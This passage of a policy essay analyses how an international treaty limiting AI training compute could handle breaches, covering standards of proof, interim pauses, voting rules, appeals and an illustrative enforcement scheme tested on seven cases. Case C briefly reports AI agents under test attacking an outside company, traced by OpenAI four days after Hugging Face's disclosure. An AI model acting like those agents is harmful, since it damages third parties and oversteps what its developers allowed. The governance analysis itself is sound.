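Suppose that wrongly pausing a cluster for a week does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a real secret training run does 20. The parties should then order a pause whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Now suppose that wrongly expelling an honest member does 20 units of harm and failing to expel a guilty one does only 5, because expulsion would also end the inspections. The parties should then expel a member only if the probability of a breach exceeds 80 per cent.

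A single standard of proof for every remedy would therefore be a mistake. In an earlier example, one discrepancy raised B's estimate of the probability that A had a secret programme from 5 to 14 per cent. On the figures in that example, 14 per cent is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify expulsion.

The parties must also decide who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related disagreement about dangerous models. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, while Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that it is dangerous. In a dispute over a breach, A should have to account for anything that can only be checked against its own records, such as what a declared cluster did last week. But A can't prove that it has no secret data centre anywhere, so B should have to identify a suspected location.

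If a state refuses to cooperate, inspectors may never get the evidence they need. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat refusal as a sign of a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and also define it as a procedural breach. But a state guarding an unrelated military secret may then look guilty.

### Pauses, votes and automatic remedies

An interim measure limits the danger while the fact-finder investigates. The mildest is an order to preserve records, which places almost no burden on the operator but doesn't stop a training run. Pausing one training run stops the suspected activity and lets the rest of the site keep operating. Switching off the whole cluster is safest, but may cut off hospitals and businesses that use it.

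Idling 5,000 chips would cost $240,000 a day at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and his co-authors use in a separate calculation. A ten-day pause would cost $2.4 million before any losses to customers. A group of governments could easily afford to compensate a party that turned out to be innocent. Interim measures would also need an expiry date, so that they could not become permanent penalties without a finding. The MIRI draft already sets one for urgent changes to compute limits. The head of the technical body can make these changes, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

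Voting is more difficult. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe set a precedent for excluding the accused from the vote when it adopted a "consensus minus one" rule in 1992, and it suspended Yugoslavia that July. But the Executive Council in the MIRI draft has only two members, the United States and China, so excluding the accused would leave one as sole judge of the other, which neither government would accept.

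A larger council helps only if the accused has few allies on it. With nine members, eight could vote on a case against the ninth. If a finding needed two thirds of them, or six votes, three allies could block it. The parties could instead let an independent panel's finding stand unless six of the eight rejected it, much as the World Trade Organization adopts a panel's report unless every member objects. The accused would then need six allies instead of three, but governments would give up much of their control over the verdict.

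Automatic remedies avoid a second political fight after a breach is found, and they are more credible because a party can't hope to talk the others out of them. But they apply even in unusual circumstances, and they lead parties to argue over the breach's grade instead, since the grade determines the remedy. They best suit light or reversible measures. For hardware controls that double as enforcement tools, Baker and his co-authors suggest requiring several parties to approve any action, so that no single government can switch off another's chips.

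### Cure, appeal and the return of rights

As in a pact between companies, any forbidden activity should stop at once, and the cure period should apply only to repairing the breach. Its length can depend on what the party has to correct. The parties could also refuse a new cure period for a repeated breach, though this might be harsh on a party that was merely unlucky.

Appeals reduce the risk of a wrong decision but add delay, especially if they suspend the remedy. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which from December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing it. An AI agreement could keep safety measures in force during an appeal and postpone only the penalties, so that a party that won its appeal would have lost some computing time but kept its vote.

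When a party has corrected its breach, someone has to restore its rights. A vote lets the other parties judge whether the change is genuine, but it also lets a rival prolong the penalty for unrelated reasons. Automatic restoration after a fixed time avoids this, though a party could wait out the penalty without correcting the breach. Restoration in stages, which might have helped in Syria's case, gives the party a reason to begin correcting it, but drafters have to define the stages in advance.

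### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is the author's illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. It assumes the compute limits in the MIRI draft, an inspectorate, and a council of nine states that includes the United States and China. For each dispute, the parties draw five independent experts by lot from an agreed list, excluding citizens of the accusing and accused states. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

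1. Inspectors may enter a site 24 hours after a party submits a complaint with evidence. Four of the five experts can cancel the inspection within 12 hours if they consider the complaint abusive.
2. If the chief inspector sees at least a 10 per cent chance of a forbidden activity, the accused must stop that activity and preserve its records. This freeze lasts up to 7 days, and the experts may extend it to 30. A party that proves innocent receives compensation from a common fund.
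3. The experts decide on the facts and the grade within 10 days of the inspectors' entry. Their finding stands unless six council members, excluding the accused, reject it.
4. The remedies in the table below follow. Heavier measures also need six votes, again without the accused.
5. The accused may appeal within 14 days to five other experts, who have 30 days to decide. Safety measures stay in force during the appeal and penalties wait.
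6. Rights return automatically as inspectors certify each correction. A suspension lapses after 180 days unless the experts find that the party is still in breach.

| Grade | Certainty required | Automatic remedy | Additional remedy by vote | Time to cure, once any forbidden activity has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | More than 50 per cent | Correction at the party's expense and an entry on its record for two years | None | 14 days |
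| Serious | 75 per cent | A year of extra inspections, and no new chips or higher training limits until the party has corrected the breach | Loss of voting rights | 30 days |
| Material | 90 per cent | The remedies for a serious breach, and inspectors seal the model and hardware involved | Loss of all benefits, or termination with the violator if it refuses to comply for 30 days | None before the remedies begin |

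All parties must keep to their training limits and continue to admit inspectors while a case is open. If the council ends the agreement with a violator, the remaining parties still owe these duties to one another. Unlike other remedies, a military strike on the wrong building cannot be reversed on appeal. The scheme does not authorize force and leaves that question to the UN Charter.

### Seven cases

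The six test cases all involve a departure from a commitment. A seventh, case G, is a false accusation. B sees power use rise suddenly at a data centre with 5,000 chips and accuses A of a forbidden training run, but the chips are only running an existing model for more customers.

| Case | Grade under the scheme | Immediate response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declaration nine days late | Minor | A reminder | The declaration arrives within the cure period, and an entry stays on the record for two years |
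| B: overrun of four per cent after a restart | Minor | The party seals the model | It deletes the model or accepts supervision of it |
| C: agents attack an outside company | Serious | The developer stops the tests and preserves its records | Tests resume after inspectors approve new safeguards, and extra inspections last a year |
| D: inspectors refused for 60 hours | Serious | A freeze from the 24th hour | Extra inspections for a year, and no new chips until the party accounts for the missing time |
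| E: hidden run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Material | A freeze on arrival | Inspectors seal the model and the cluster, and the council votes on the party's benefits |
| F: eight overruns in a year | Serious from the fourth | A review of the developer's controls | A lower working limit until the controls pass inspection |
| G: false accusation | None | A freeze of three days | Compensation, and no entry on the record |

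Cases A and B need little from the scheme because the party corrects its own mistake. The main benefit is that the other parties know in advance they may not do more.

In Case C, OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to connect the attack with its own agents. Until then, nobody knew whom to accuse, so a procedure that begins with a complaint against a named party could not have started. The parties would need a further rule requiring every developer to search its logs within, say, 48 hours of a report of an unexplained attack. That might have identified the source two days sooner. The search would burden every developer, and a dishonest one could report that it had found nothing.

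In case D, A can ignore the freeze as easily as it ignored the inspectors, because it controls the building and the switches. Outsiders can still measure the site's power use. The experts could then assume that the chips had worked on the most dangerous task available for the whole 60 hours. For 5,000 chips that is 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the limit. But if a declared run at the site had already used 6 × 10^23, the total would exceed the limit, and A would have to treat the resulting model as forbidden until its records proved otherwise. This would remove most of what A could gain by keeping inspectors out.

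The outcome of Case E depends on when B discovers the cluster. If B finds it ten days into the run, the scheme lets inspectors in on day 11, when more than a third of the training remains. If B finds it after day 17, inspectors can only seal the finished model and look for copies. They may not find them all, since a thief or an engineer can carry a model away on a disk.

In case F, the experts have to decide whether the overruns came from chance or poor practice. On the earlier assumptions, a careful developer with 20 runs a year will have four or more overruns in only about 1.6 per cent of years, so it is sensible to raise the grade at the fourth overrun, long before the eighth. With 20 such developers, however, one would reach four by chance about every three years.

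In Case G, the inspectors start with a 14 per cent probability of a forbidden run and order a freeze, which will be wrong about six times out of seven. They enter after 24 hours and need perhaps three days to confirm from the records that nobody was training a model. At $2 per chip-hour, A receives $720,000 for the idle chips. B could idle a competitor's data centre for weeks each year by complaining repeatedly, so the experts should be able to make an accuser pay the compensation if it had no reasonable grounds.

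Under the MIRI draft, A would have had five days to explain itself, with no automatic freeze. But if A were China or the United States, it could have refused an inspection, leaving B with only its suspicion and a right to take protective action alone. Three days of lost computing time is a small loss compared with the sabotage of a compliant data centre.

The scheme is weakest when the United States or China commits a material breach. The other eight council members could refuse to sell that country chips or manufacturing equipment and exclude it from shared research, and losing foreign suppliers would hurt either country. But they could not open a guarded data centre on its territory, and most of them would hesitate to vote against it.
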